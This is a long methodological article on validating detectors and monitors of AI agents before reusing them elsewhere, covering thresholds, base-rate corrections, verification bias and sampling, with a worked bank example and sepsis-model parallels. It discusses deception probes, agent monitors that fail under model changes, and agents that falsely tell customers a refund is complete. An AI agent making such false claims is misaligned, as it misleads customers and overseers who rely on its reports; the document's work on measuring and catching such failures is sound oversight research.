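Precision this low occurs in practice. Snowflake, a data-platform company, reviewed 610 sessions that its own detector had flagged for dangerous activity by AI agents or their users. It confirmed 21 detections, or 3.4%. Another 2 were candidates, 26 needed more context, and 561 were authorised work, such as permission checks and defensive security reviews. Even if all 28 open cases were real, precision would be 8%.

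These figures are a vendor's count of its own alarms, and Snowflake says it doesn't present them as production accuracy. The review covered only flagged sessions, so it can't show how many dangerous sessions the detector missed, or whether precision was low because such sessions are rare or because the detector flags too many safe sessions. In its plans for the next phase, the company cites an accuracy of 98.2% with fast decision models. A detector with that accuracy can still have low precision. If one session in 1,000 were dangerous, a detector with a sensitivity and specificity of 98.2% would have a precision of about 5%.

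### Why a good AUROC can hide a bad threshold

AUROC depends only on the order of the scores. If every conversation scored 0.2 lower at the bank than a comparable one at the airline, the AUROC would stay the same. But a false claim that would score 0.87 at the airline would score 0.67 at the bank, below the threshold of 0.80.

Suppose the scores of failed and sound conversations each follow a bell curve, with equal spread and means two standard deviations apart. The AUROC is then 0.92. The airline sets its threshold to flag 10% of sound conversations, and the bank keeps that threshold.

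| Scores at the bank | Sensitivity | False-alarm rate | AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|
| Same as at the airline | 76% | 10% | 0.92 |
| One standard deviation higher | 96% | 39% | 0.92 |
| One standard deviation lower | 39% | 1% | 0.92 |

A shift like this can have a simple cause. The classifier adds up word weights, so if masking names and amounts removes words that usually lower the score, most scores will rise. The bank could correct for this by raising the threshold by the same amount.

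A classifier with a high AUROC can also fail at low false-alarm rates, and changing the threshold can't fix this. Suppose 5% of sound conversations score higher than every false claim, and the other 95% score lower than every false claim. The AUROC is 0.95, but any threshold that limits false alarms to 1% of sound conversations lies above all the false claims, so the classifier catches none of them.

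Shen, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Rethinking AI-Generated Text Detection*, found a similar result in classifiers that separate AI-written from human-written text. They trained each classifier on one collection of texts and tested it on others. One classifier had an AUROC of 0.931 on a new collection and caught 52.9% of the AI-written texts at a false-alarm rate of 1%, while another had an AUROC of 0.920 on a different collection but caught only 4.2%. They also found that such classifiers can label human-written texts as AI-written with high confidence when the subject matter changes. These classifiers aren't failure detectors, but someone operating a failure detector who has to keep false alarms rare would face the same problem.

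### An error in setting a threshold

A threshold can be wrong even in the source setting. The Apollo probe for deception scores each token of a reply and averages the scores. Its developers, Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues, reported in 2025 that it caught at least 96% of deceptive replies at a false-alarm rate of 1%. Cooney and colleagues could reproduce this only by copying an apparent discrepancy between the paper and its released code. The paper describes a threshold above the average scores of 99% of ordinary replies, but the code pooled the tokens of all those replies and set the threshold above 99% of the individual token scores. With the threshold set as the paper describes, the probe caught 73.2% of deceptive replies in a role-play test set, down from 96%.

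The correction changed the threshold but not the scores, so the error would not have affected the AUROC. Sensitivity fell after the correction, so the original threshold must have been too low and would have flagged more than 1% of the ordinary replies. This is possibly because long replies supply most of the tokens, so a few short replies with high averages hardly affect the pooled figure. Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues had noted that small changes, such as reading a different layer of the model, could change the detection rate a lot.

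A probe can have low sensitivity even when its threshold is in the right place. The Apollo probe had an AUROC of 0.75 on trained lies. If its scores followed bell curves like those above, it would catch about 9% of those lies at a false alarm rate of exactly 1%, for a balanced accuracy of 0.54. Its actual balanced accuracy of 0.52 is close to what a strict, correctly placed threshold would give.

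### What recalibration can repair

If only the base rate differs between settings, the bank can keep the classifier and reinterpret its scores. Suppose 87% of the airline's conversations with a score of 0.87 contain a false claim, which is odds of 6.7 to 1. Going from a base rate of 10% to 1% divides the odds by 11, so at the bank the same score means odds of about 0.61 to 1, or a probability of 38%. The bank needs to know its own base rate to make this correction, and the result will be wrong if the error rates have changed too.

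If the scores have shifted but kept their order, the bank can reset the threshold. It could flag the top-scoring 2% of its own conversations, which requires no labels. This sets the number of alarms, but not how many of them are real. If the bank has a set of conversations that it knows contain no failures, it could instead choose the threshold that flags 5% of them, which sets the false-alarm rate.

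Choosing a new threshold doesn't help if a detector's scores no longer separate failed runs from healthy ones. Dubey reports such a case in a single-author preprint from August 2026. He fitted his log-based monitor to healthy runs of an agent that used a Qwen model, then moved it to an agent that used a Llama model, with matching tasks, tools and planted faults. On the Llama agent, the monitor's AUROC was 0.527, and it raised an alarm on 75% of healthy runs. A monitor fitted to healthy Llama runs had an AUROC of 0.885 on the same agent, so the agent's failures were detectable.

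Dubey calls this recalibration, but he refitted the monitor's whole model of normal behaviour as well as its threshold. The improvement therefore supports collecting healthy runs in the new setting, but it doesn't show that adjusting the threshold alone would help. The monitor also dropped to chance when he moved it from the Qwen model to a smaller one in the same family. That result is less clear, because even a refitted monitor scored only 0.556 on the smaller model.

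In another test, the monitor still ranked failed runs above healthy ones most of the time, but its alarms caught few failures. On AFTraj-2K, an outside dataset with 1,111 healthy runs and 771 failed ones, it had an AUROC of 0.745. At a threshold meant to give 5% false alarms, it caught 4.8% of the failures. If the false-alarm rate really was 5%, flagging runs at random would have caught about as many. Dubey attributes this partly to timing. His monitor accumulates evidence over several steps, and 61% of the failures ended within three steps of the point where the run went wrong. When at least nine steps followed, it caught 51%, but few failures lasted that long.

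On a second outside dataset, ATBench, the monitor's AUROC was 0.779, only slightly higher than on AFTraj-2K, but it caught 31% of the unsafe runs. If the scores were bell-shaped and the false alarm rate were 5%, the monitor would be expected to catch about 24% of unsafe runs on AFTraj-2K and 29% on ATBench. An operator who knew only the two AUROCs would have had no reason to expect such different results.

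Refitting in the new setting doesn't guarantee the intended false-alarm rate either. In Dubey's 55-run study of fabricated figures, the monitor still raised false alarms on 36% of healthy runs after he fitted it to healthy runs at the same temperature. Fixed checks did much better on the failures they covered. One recomputes the agent's stated total from its tool results, and another confirms that the agent made every required call. On Llama, with nothing retuned, the checks caught all 110 failures and flagged none of the 10 healthy runs. Ten runs are too few to rule out a false-alarm rate as high as 26%, but the checks had also flagged none of 127 healthy runs on Qwen. Both models worked on the same tasks, so these results are evidence that the checks still work when the model changes, but they don't test a change of product.

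Teams sometimes assume error rates that nobody has measured. Dubey simulated a system in which the monitor passes suspicious steps to an LLM judge, and at first he assumed that the judge would catch 90% of failures with 2% false alarms. The simulated system kept 82% of the detections that the judge would make if it checked every step. He then measured a real judge, which caught 55% of failures with 5% false alarms. With these rates, the simulated system kept 43%.

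### Correcting a count

A bank that wants to know how often its agent makes false claims can't just count alarms. The share of conversations the detector flags, $p$, includes both correct and false alarms:

$$p = \pi s + (1-\pi)(1-c)$$

Solving for $\pi$ gives the true failure rate:

$$\pi = \frac{p + c - 1}{s + c - 1}$$

This is the Rogan–Gladen correction, published in 1978 for estimating how common a disease is from an imperfect screening test. *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* (Lee, Zeng and colleagues, 2025) applies it to LLM judges and shows that an uncorrected count is too high when the true rate is below $(1-c)/(2-s-c)$ and too low when it is above. With the airline's error rates, that value is 33%, so the uncorrected count would overstate nearly any realistic rate of false refund claims.

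In the bank's case with a specificity of 85%, the classifier flags 15.75% of conversations. If the bank applies the airline's error rates, it gets

$$\frac{0.1575 + 0.95 - 1}{0.90 + 0.95 - 1} = 12.6\%$$

With its own error rates, it gets the true figure:

$$\frac{0.1575 + 0.85 - 1}{0.90 + 0.85 - 1} = 1\%$$

The mistaken estimate looks plausible, and nothing in the alarm counts would warn the bank that it is more than twelve times too high.

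Even small errors in specificity matter when failures are rare. If the bank put the classifier's specificity at 86% instead of 85%, it would estimate a failure rate of 2.3%. At 84%, it would get −0.3%, which is impossible. Suppose the bank measures specificity on 200 conversations without failures and runs the classifier on 10,000 others. The formula from Lee and colleagues would then give the corrected rate a standard error of about 3.4 percentage points, more than three times the rate. Nearly all of this error comes from uncertainty about specificity, so labelling more failures would barely help.

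The correction divides by $s + c - 1$, known as Youden's index. It is 1 for a perfect detector and 0 for one that flags failures and non-failures equally often. The smaller it is, the more the correction magnifies errors in its inputs. *Robust LLM Evaluation with Boundedly Bad Judges* (2026) therefore explicitly assumes that the judge does better than random guessing.

Researchers reuse error rates measured on one set of cases to correct counts on another. *On the limits and opportunities of AI reviewers* (2026) used an automatic classifier to decide whether two reviewers of a scientific paper had made similar points. The classifier had a sensitivity of 87.1% and a specificity of 96.8% on labelled pairs, and the researchers used these figures to correct its counts over 65,704 pairs. None of the labelled pairs had two human reviewers, so the correction assumes that the error rates carry over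 to such pairs, an assumption the paper calls plausible but untested.

Measured error rates can also be wrong for the cases that carry the most weight. *Measuring the Prevalence of Policy Violating Content with ML Assisted Sampling* (2026) notes that an LLM labeller may do worse on posts with many views. If a platform weights violations by views but measures the labeller's errors on a convenient, unweighted set, its correction for those errors will be inaccurate. The paper's remedy is to draw the validation cases by the same sampling method as the main count and weight them the same way.

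#### When the alarm rate is zero

No correction can recover a failure rate from an alarm that is unrelated to the failure. In *Catching One in Five*, Zhang, Wang and Lei (2026) studied their company's food-ordering agent. In 100 test conversations, its automatic quality gate raised no alarms, while human reviewers confirmed 23 defects. A detector that never flags anything has a sensitivity of 0 and a specificity of 1, so the Rogan–Gladen correction gives zero divided by zero.

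In a set of 220 conversations, the LLM judge behind the system wrote notes about suspected bugs in 125. Of these notes, 114 described faults in confirming orders or keeping track of the cart. The scoring form had no category for either, and the judge filed 113 of the 114 under "brand voice". In any case, the gate didn't use the judge's scores and responded only when the agent crashed, returned nothing or broke a fixed rule.

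In an earlier set of 381 conversations, the gate had raised 121 alarms, all because the agent returned no response. The alarm rate fell from 32% in that set to 0% in the later one because the agent had stopped hanging. The gate had never measured the quality of the agent's answers, but a manager who compared the two sets might have concluded from the drop that the agent's service had improved.

### Combining a few human labels with many automated ones

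The bank could avoid relying on error rates from another setting by labelling a random sample of its own conversations. Suppose it labels 400 and finds 4 false claims, while the classifier flags 63 of the same 400. The classifier overcounts by 59 in 400, or 14.75 percentage points. The bank subtracts this from the 15.75% alarm rate on 10,000 unlabelled conversations and gets an estimated false-claim rate of 1%. This method, called prediction-powered inference, doesn't require separate estimates of sensitivity and specificity.

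Chen, Lu and colleagues (2026) found in *Efficient Inference for Noisy LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation* that this method gives more precise estimates than the Rogan–Gladen correction. But it may still be less precise than ignoring the classifier. By their formulas, the bank's estimate has a standard error of 1.8 percentage points, compared with 0.5 if the bank simply reported 4 in 400. Subtracting the classifier's many false alarms adds more noise than its correct alarms remove.

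A refined version avoids this by giving the automated labels a weight $\lambda$:

$$\text{estimate} = \text{failure rate in the sample} + \lambda\,(\text{alarm rate elsewhere} - \text{alarm rate in the sample})$$

The method uses the weight that makes the estimate most precise. A weight of 1 gives the original method, and a weight of 0 ignores the classifier. At the bank, the best weight is about 0.05, and the 400 labels give as precise an estimate as about 417 would without the classifier. At the airline, where failures are more common and there are fewer false alarms, 400 labels would be as good as about 860. An automated detector can therefore save a lot of labelling in one setting and almost none in another.

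Lee and colleagues found a similar limit when they corrected the verdicts of seven LLM judges on a public collection of chatbot comparisons. No judge was accurate enough to make the corrected estimate more precise than an estimate from the same number of human labels alone. A smaller judge, GPT-4.1-mini, was accurate enough to do so on an easier benchmark.

#### What each method assumes

Chen and colleagues favour prediction-powered inference, while Lee and colleagues prefer Rogan–Gladen because it still works when the labelled data have a different failure rate. Chen and colleagues assume that the labelled cases are a random sample of the cases the team wants to measure. Lee and colleagues also consider labels from another setting, assuming that sensitivity and specificity are the same in both.

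The table shows what the bank would get from samples so large that chance has no effect. The prediction-powered estimate is the original version, with a weight of 1.

| | Only the base rate changes | Specificity also falls to 85% |
|---|---|---|
| True rate at the bank | 1% | 1% |
| Raw alarm rate | 5.85% | 15.75% |
| Rogan–Gladen, airline's labels | 1% | 12.6% |
| Prediction-powered, airline's labels | 2.35% | 12.25% |
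| Either method, bank's own labels | 1% | 1% |

Rogan–Gladen is the better choice for borrowed labels if the bank has good reason to think that the error rates carry over, but the evidence on changes of setting gives it little. With its own labels, the bank can use either method, but it has to label a random sample of conversations. If it labelled only flagged conversations, as Snowflake did in its review, it could estimate precision but not the failure rate.

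### When two failure rates can be compared

Suppose the bank and the airline want to know whose agent makes more false claims. They can compare their alarm rates only if the classifier treats similar cases alike at both companies. Measurement invariance is the condition that equal failures get equal scores in both settings, and so do equal non-failures. For a score $S$ and a failure status $Y$, it means

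$$P(S \mid Y, \text{airline}) = P(S \mid Y, \text{bank})$$

It doesn't require the companies to have the same failure rate. If it holds, sensitivity and specificity are the same at both, and the difference between alarm rates is

$$p_{\text{bank}} - p_{\text{airline}} = (s + c - 1)(\pi_{\text{bank}} - \pi_{\text{airline}})$$

With a sensitivity of 90% and a specificity of 95%, the alarm rates would be 5.85% and 13.5%. The difference is 7.65 percentage points when the true difference is 9, so the comparison correctly favors the bank but understates its advantage. If specificity falls to 85% at the bank, the bank would wrongly appear worse.

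| | Airline | Bank | Bank minus airline |
|---|---|---|---|
| True failure rate | 10% | 1% | −9 points |
| Alarm rate | 13.5% | 15.75% | +2.25 points |
| Corrected with the airline's error rates | 10% | 12.6% | +2.6 points |
| Each corrected with its own error rates | 10% | 1% | −9 points |

The shared correction makes the comparison slightly worse, because it magnifies the difference that the bank's extra false alarms created.

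Fiedler (2026), in *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation*, found a reversal like this in real data. Two LLM judges marked answers to biology questions by Gemma 3 12B and Qwen 2.5 7B. Gemma was 4.8 percentage points more accurate, but the judges were much worse at telling its right answers from its wrong ones. Youden's index for one judge, Mistral Large, was 0.38 on Qwen's answers and 0.09 on Gemma's. The uncorrected verdicts put Gemma 12.7 points behind. A Rogan–Gladen correction with shared error rates put it 33 points behind, with a 95% interval from 19 to 49 points.

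Correcting each model's score with error rates specific to that model removed the false confidence, but the interval was too wide to be useful, running from 64 points behind to 53 points ahead. The refined form of prediction-powered inference correctly put Gemma ahead but overstated its lead, at 15 points. None of the methods gave a good estimate with a judge this poor.

Fiedler recommends checking whether Youden's index differs between the models before sharing error rates, and treats a small difference as necessary but not sufficient for sharing them. On the mathematics questions in his study, the difference could have been zero, yet the shared correction still put Gemma 9 points behind when the models were practically equal. The index also combines sensitivity and specificity, so it can stay the same when both change. For example, a sensitivity of 80% and a specificity of 95% give the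 same index, 0.75, as the bank's 90% and 85%. If the bank used those rates instead of its own, it would estimate a failure rate of 14.3%. The bank should therefore compare sensitivity and specificity separately.

Invariance can hold for part of the data. In the bank's case, the extra false alarms all come from disputed card payments, while the false-alarm rate on simple refunds is 5% at both companies. If sensitivity on simple refunds also matches, the companies can compare their agents fairly on those conversations, but they still won't know which agent makes more false claims overall. Lee and colleagues describe a similar relaxation of their method, in which error rates may depend on other features of a case as long as cases that share those features have the same error rates.

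If each company corrects its count with its own labels, the classifier no longer has to perform the same way at every company, but reviewers still have to apply the same definitions for the counts to be comparable. Suppose the bank's reviewers label "your refund is on its way" as false until somebody approves the refund, while the airline's reviewers accept it. Both corrected rates could be right by their own definitions, yet the bank's would be higher for an agent that behaved the same way. With more labels of the same kind, the companies would estimate this misleading difference more precisely, but they wouldn't remove it.

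## How to validate a detector before reusing it

The bank can find out how well the classifier works in its own system only through local validation, which means testing it on labelled cases from that system before relying on it. The eight steps below start with those that take the least work, so the bank can end the project after a bad result, before anyone labels thousands of conversations.

1. State what the detector is for and which errors are tolerable.
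2. Compare the two settings' definitions of the failure.
3. List the differences between the settings.
4. Run the confounder tests.
5. Run the detector silently on target cases.
6. Label a sample without seeing the detector's scores.
7. Compare the detector with a simple rule and with a newly built detector.
8. Accept it, move its threshold, retrain it or reject it, by criteria fixed beforehand.

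Medicine has dealt with this problem for longer, because hospitals often buy a prediction model that somebody else developed on other patients.

### What happened with a sepsis alarm

In 2018 Epic Systems, which makes hospital records software, released a model that scores each patient's risk of sepsis, a reaction to infection that can make organs fail. Hundreds of US hospitals installed it. *External Validation of a Widely Implemented Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model* (Wong, Otles and colleagues, 2021) tested it on 38,455 hospital stays at Michigan Medicine, 7% of which involved sepsis. The model's AUROC was 0.63, compared with 0.76 to 0.83 in Epic's documents, according to Fierce Healthcare's *Epic's widely used sepsis prediction model falls short among Michigan Medicine patients*. At the hospital's threshold, the model caught 33% of sepsis cases, and 12% of its alarms were correct.

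*Patient Versus Prediction-Level Evaluation of a Dynamic Clinical Prediction Model of Sepsis* notes that outside tests of the same model have produced AUROCs from 0.47 to 0.83. A hospital that relied on any one of these tests could have badly misjudged how well the model works on its own patients.

Epic released a second version of its sepsis model in 2022, which hospitals can retrain on their own records. In *Multicenter Prospective Validation of an Updated Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model*, Wong, Currey and colleagues (2026) tested this version on 227,091 stays at four health systems, all of which had retrained it. To make the results comparable, they used the threshold at each system at which the model caught 60% of sepsis cases.

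| | Michigan | Oregon | Emory | MetroHealth |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stays with sepsis | 4.1% | 6.4% | 3.5% | 1.8% |
| AUROC | 0.82 | 0.85 | 0.90 | 0.92 |
| Threshold that catches 60% | 14 | 29 | 37 | 35 |
| False-alarm rate | 17% | 12% | 6% | 4% |
| Precision | 13% | 26% | 25% | 20% |

The new version did better than the old one at all four sites, but its performance still differed across them after retraining. If Michigan had copied Emory's threshold, it would have caught fewer than 60% of its sepsis cases. Oregon had the highest precision because sepsis was most common there, even though its AUROC was second-lowest. The study can't show how the model would do without retraining, and it recommends that each health system test the model locally.

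*There is no such thing as a validated prediction model* (Van Calster, Steyerberg and colleagues, 2023) argues that researchers should expect a model's performance to vary, because patients differ between hospitals, hospitals measure the same things in different ways, and both patients and measurements change over time. A successful test therefore supports a claim about only one place and period. Van Calster and his colleagues want researchers to do more validation and spend less effort developing new models.

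A detector's performance can also stay steady for a while. Dutta, McMurry and colleagues (2026), in *Performance of a Sepsis Prediction Model Across Different Sepsis Definitions*, followed the second version of Epic's sepsis model week by week in one hospital group from March to August 2024 and detected no drift, though they needed local labels to check.

Both 2026 studies follow TRIPOD+AI, a 2024 checklist for reporting tests of prediction models. Researchers who use it describe, among other things, where their cases came from, how they defined the outcome, how they kept the people judging outcomes blind, and how they chose the sample size. The checklist sets no minimum performance, so following it doesn't show that a model performs well. The bank could use the same headings to report its own test, since an engineer who later switches the agent to a new model will need to know exactly what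 the bank tested.

### Before anyone labels a conversation

The bank handles 1,000 conversations a day and wants the classifier to choose the 50 that its reviewers have time to read. It will accept up to nine false alarms in ten, because a reviewer can dismiss one in a few minutes, but the classifier must catch at least half of the false refund claims. The bank also writes down that it won't use the alarms to hold back replies or to compare its alarm rate with the airline's, because those uses need better evidence.

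The statement of use has to specify what counts as one case. At Michigan, 13% of the hospital stays that Epic's second model flagged involved sepsis. But the model scores each patient every 15 minutes, and only 2% of the scores above the threshold were followed by sepsis within four hours. A doctor who gets a message for each high score would find the alarm much less useful than you would expect from the 13%. The bank likewise has to choose between counting conversations and counting messages.

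Next, the bank compares definitions. The University of Michigan's *Popular sepsis prediction tool less accurate than claimed* reports that a researcher from the 2021 sepsis study said Epic's analysis wasn't wrong, but thought its definition of sepsis, based on billing codes, was too imprecise to be clinically meaningful. Dutta and colleagues measured how much the definition can matter by testing the model on the same 198,494 hospital visits under three definitions of sepsis. The number of sepsis cases ranged from 2,366 to 5,832 and the AUROC from 0.85 to 0.94. The AUROC was highest under a definition that hospitals use for quality reports, although the model was trained with a different one.

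To compare its definition with the airline's, the bank can ask its reviewers to relabel 50 of the claims the airline labeled false, using the bank's own rule. If the reviewers decide that 15 of them aren't false, the airline tested the detector on a somewhat different failure from the one the bank wants to catch. The relabeling takes an afternoon and may also show that the bank hasn't yet decided how to label pending refunds.

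The engineers then write down how each difference in model, task, tools, users, language and logging could affect the score. They can test some of these effects, such as that of the masking, on the airline's own transcripts.

They should also look for cases that the detector can't score. Epic's second model gives no reliable score in the first hour unless the patient has had a complete blood count, and hospitals differ in how quickly they do that test. Wong, Currey and colleagues therefore left out patients who met the criteria for sepsis within that hour without a blood count. These patients made up 30% of sepsis cases at Michigan. The model caught 60% of the remaining cases there, or 42% of all cases if the excluded patients count as missed. The bank should likewise count a false claim as missed if the conversation has no score because part of its log is absent.

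The engineers run the confounder tests last in this stage. They use matched pairs, edits and planted claims in a test copy of the bank's system to separate the false claim from apologies, slow calls and particular wording, then check whether the score still depends on the claim. If it doesn't, they can stop here, because they don't need a classifier to send slow calls for review.

### Running the detector silently

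In a silent run, the detector scores real conversations and stores the scores, but nobody sees or acts on them. Dutta and colleagues tested the sepsis model this way before deciding whether to use it.

The main reason to run a detector silently is that its alarms can change the labels. If a supervisor sees a correct alarm and issues the refund by hand, the alarm will later count as false, as happened with the $120 refund that the airline's clerk issued. In hospitals, a false alarm can instead count as correct. The definition of sepsis that Wong, Currey and colleagues used requires doctors to have ordered a culture and antibiotics, and an alarm may prompt a doctor to order both, which makes the patient more likely to meet the definition. The four health systems couldn't switch their alarms off because they relied on them to treat patients. Sepsis rates stayed the same after the new model arrived,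 which is some evidence that the alarms didn't inflate the results much.

A silent run also shows how many alarms to expect. At the airline's threshold, the classifier might flag 160 of the bank's 1,000 conversations a day, more than three times what the reviewers can read. The bank can raise the threshold until the classifier flags only 50 a day. It should do this before the labelled test, so that it tests the threshold it will use.

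Ten days of traffic would supply 10,000 conversations, but drawing them from several weeks would be better because fees and complaints may cluster at the end of the month. The bank also has to wait until its second system has approved or dropped each refund before anyone labels the conversation.

### How many failures a claim requires

The sample size depends mostly on how many failures it contains. If a detector misses a share $m$ of failures, the probability that it catches all of $n$ randomly chosen ones is

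$$(1-m)^n$$

To claim with 95% confidence that the detector misses fewer than 5% of failures, the bank needs to test it on enough failures that a detector with a 5% miss rate would catch them all at most 5% of the time. Since 0.95⁵⁹ is 0.048 and 0.95⁵⁸ is 0.051, it needs 59 failures and no misses. If 1% of conversations contain a failure, the bank would have to label about 5,900 random conversations to find 59, which would take 295 hours at three minutes each.

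A detector that misses only 2% of failures has a 30% chance of passing this test, which requires catching all 59. If the bank allows one miss, it needs 93 failures, or about 9,300 conversations.

Weaker claims need much less data. If the classifier catches 24 of 30 failures, the 95% interval for its sensitivity runs from 61% to 92%. That is enough for a bank that needs to catch at least half of failures, and the test takes about 3,000 random conversations. Calculating the minimum sample size before starting, as Dutta and colleagues did, is a good way to find out early if a planned test can't answer the question.

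The bank may be able to reduce these numbers by excluding conversations that can't contain the failure. A false refund claim has to mention a refund, so if the agent mentions refunds in only one conversation in five, the base rate among those conversations is 5%. Engineers would then need to label about 1,180 conversations to find 59 failures, instead of 5,900. They would also need to check the filter on some of the excluded conversations, particularly the Spanish ones, where the agent may say "reembolso" or "devolución".

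### What reviewing only the alarms hides

The bank can't estimate sensitivity by labeling only the flagged conversations, even if most of the failures are there. Suppose the classifier flags 500 of the 10,000 conversations in the silent run, and reviewers confirm 100 of them as false refund claims. The precision is 20%. But the reviewers didn't read the other 9,500 conversations, so they couldn't find any failures the classifier missed. If the bank calculates sensitivity from the failures it knows about, it gets 100 out of 100, and it would get the same figure if the classifier had missed thousands. Medical researchers call this verification bias, which arises when a test's result determines which patients get the more reliable examination.

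The bank can correct it by also labelling a random sample of the other 9,500 conversations. Suppose it labels 475, or one in 20, and finds 2 false claims. Each represents about 20, so the classifier missed about 40 false claims.

| | False refund claims | How the bank knows |
|---|---|---|
| Flagged (500) | 100 | Reviewers read all 500 |
| Not flagged (9,500) | about 40 | 2 in a random 475, multiplied by 20 |
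| Sensitivity | about 71% | 100 of 140 |

The estimate is imprecise because it is based on only 2 failures in 475 conversations. The true number among the 9,500 could plausibly be anywhere from about 5 to 144, so the 95% interval for sensitivity runs from roughly 41% to 95%, and the bank can't tell whether the classifier catches even half of the false claims. If the classifier missed 40 claims, a random 475 conversations would contain none of them about 13% of the time, and the bank would then have estimated a sensitivity of 100%. Labelling four times as many unflagged conversations and finding 8 false claims would narrow the interval to about 56% to 85%.

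The labellers shouldn't know which conversations the classifier flagged, because they may look harder for a false claim in those conversations, or read an ambiguous sentence as one. The engineers should shuffle all 975 conversations together and remove the scores. They should also give the labellers the payment records, which aren't part of the classifier's input.

### Sampling by score

The bank can use its labels more efficiently by sampling unflagged conversations at different rates depending on their scores. Most of the missed claims probably have scores just below the threshold, so the bank labels a larger share of the conversations in that range. It then weights each missed claim it finds by the inverse of the sampling rate. For example, if it labels one in 20 conversations in a score range, each missed claim it finds there counts as 20.

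| Rank by score | Conversations | Labelled | False claims found | Each counts as | Estimated total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Top 500 (flagged) | 500 | 500 | 100 | 1 | 100 |
| Next 1,500 | 1,500 | 300 | 6 | 5 | 30 |
| Remaining 8,000 | 8,000 | 800 | 1 | 10 | 10 |
| Total | 10,000 | 1,600 | 107 | | 140 |

Without the weights, the bank would calculate a failure rate of 6.7% (107 in 1,600) instead of the weighted 1.4%. It would also put the classifier's sensitivity at 93% instead of 71%.

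With this sample, the 95% interval for sensitivity runs from roughly 52% to 87%. The improvement over the first sample comes mostly from labelling more conversations. If the bank had spread the same 1,100 labels evenly over the 9,500 unflagged conversations, the standard error of the number of missed claims would be about a fifth larger. Sampling by score helps only this much because the classifier gives some false claims very low scores, and the bank can't find those without labelling many sound conversations. If the scores had no relation to failure, sampling by score would make the estimate worse.

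The lowest band is worth checking even though it seems to contain almost nothing. Even if the 800 conversations had included no false claims, the whole band of 8,000 could still contain about 30. The classifier is worst at recognising these failures, such as those in Spanish, so the bank should closely read any that it finds.

### Comparing the alternatives and deciding

A sensitivity of 71% and a precision of 20% would be far better than we should expect from the evidence on transfer. If the AUROC were 0.69, as in Advani's test between airline and retail conversations, and the scores followed bell curves, the classifier would catch about 15% of the false claims at the same false alarm rate. Even a good result may not justify using the classifier if a simpler method works as well.

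The engineers can write a rule that flags a conversation if the agent says a refund is complete but the second system hasn't approved it. They run it on the same 10,000 conversations and label any alarms they haven't already labelled. In this invented example, the rule flags 200 conversations, and 70 of them contain a false claim, compared with 55 of the classifier's top 200, so the rule is better for the first 200 alarms. But 40 of the classifier's 100 correct alarms are on claims that the rule misses, mostly because the agent used words the engineers hadn't thought of. The bank could put the rule's alarms first in the queue and fill the remaining places with the classifier's highest scores.

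The comparison also needs a detector built for the bank, which could be a large language model with the bank's definition in its prompt and access to the tool calls. A prompted model needs no training labels, so the engineers can test it on all the labelled conversations. They should still apply the weights, because a claim in the lowest band represents ten conversations whichever detector catches it. If they train a classifier instead, they must exclude its training conversations from the test.

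The bank can then make its decision by criteria that it wrote down before labelling:

| Result | Decision |
|---|---|
| The detector meets the limits at the planned threshold and adds enough to the rule | Accept it for the stated use |
| It ranks cases well but meets the limits only at another threshold | Move the threshold and test again on new cases |
| It ranks cases poorly, but a detector trained on the bank's conversations does well | Retrain it |
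| It adds little to the rule, or no detector meets the limits | Reject it |
| The interval is too wide to decide | Treat it as not yet accepted |

The bank required the interval for sensitivity to lie entirely above 50%, precision to be at least 10%, and the classifier to find at least 20 false claims that the rule misses. The interval starts at 52%, precision is 20%, and the classifier finds 40 such claims, so the bank accepts it for the review queue. If the lowest band had contained two false claims instead of one, the interval would have started at about 48% and the classifier would have failed. A team has to fix its limit before seeing the results, because with a result this close it could otherwise choose a limit that justifies either decision.

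In his framework for agents that modify themselves, Lonkar says that a team that changes the candidate in response to test results must test the new version on new cases, because the old ones are no longer an independent check. Likewise, if the bank searches its 1,600 labelled conversations for the detector threshold that gives the best figures, those figures will overstate the detector's performance, and the bank needs another sample to measure by how much.

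### Planting faults on a schedule

Engineers can also test a monitor by breaking the system at a known moment and timing how long the alarm takes. In August 2026, an independent author proposed standard procedures for this test in *Benchmarking Methodology for Output Behavior Fault Detection* (Gaikwad, 2026). A companion document, *Benchmarking Terminology for Output Behavior Fault Detection*, defines the terms. Both are Internet-Drafts, working documents that individuals can submit to the Internet Engineering Task Force, which publishes internet standards. Both expire in February 2027, and neither is a standard.

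The drafts concern monitors that track rates, such as the share of replies that the supplied documents don't support. The tester freezes the detector's settings, including its thresholds and the version of any LLM judge, and defines in advance what will count as a detection. The tester then measures the normal rate, raises it by a known amount and records how long the monitor takes to respond. After removing the fault and waiting for the monitor to settle, the tester repeats this at least 20 times for each type and size of fault. The tester must also run the system without faults for at least as long as with them. The false alarms from that period must be reported alongside the detection times, because a monitor that raises alarms all the time could look fast.

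Much of this would improve the bank's own test. Freezing the settings prevents engineers from adjusting the threshold halfway through, and declaring the signal in advance prevents them from counting an unrelated alarm as a success. But 20 trials are so few that a monitor could detect all 20 faults and still have a miss rate of up to 14% for such faults, by the same calculation as for the 59 failures.

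In the drafts, two faults also count as equivalent if they change the measured rate by the same amount, whatever their cause. That is questionable for a text classifier, which can catch false claims with one cause and miss those with another, so the planted faults in the bank should vary in cause as well as size.

Gaikwad points out that operators can't use production records to measure what share of faults they detect, because undetected faults don't appear in those records. This is true of a bank that keeps records only of its alarms. If the bank also keeps a random sample of unflagged conversations and the payment records, it can at least estimate how many faults it missed.

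The drafts set no pass mark, and Gaikwad writes that a measured value has no meaning outside the test environment. Results are comparable only if the detector's settings, the system it monitors, the requests, the volume of traffic and the point of observation are the same. By that rule, the bank couldn't rely on the airline's detection rate, but the airline could share its test procedure.

### When to test again

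The bank's results apply to the agent, customers and logs it had during the silent run. Some later changes should prompt a new test, though not always a full one.

| Change | What to repeat |
|---|---|
| A new model or new instructions for the agent | Silent run and labelled sample |
| A new tool, product, language or group of customers | Labelled sample from the new conversations |
| A change in logging or masking | Old conversations scored in both formats, then a new threshold if the scores shift |
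| A new version of the detector, or of the model behind an LLM judge | Old labelled conversations scored again, then a new sample |
| A new definition of the failure | Relabelling of the old sample |
| An unexplained change in the alarm rate | Random samples of flagged and unflagged conversations |
| Use of the alarms to train or select the agent | Everything, including the confounder tests |

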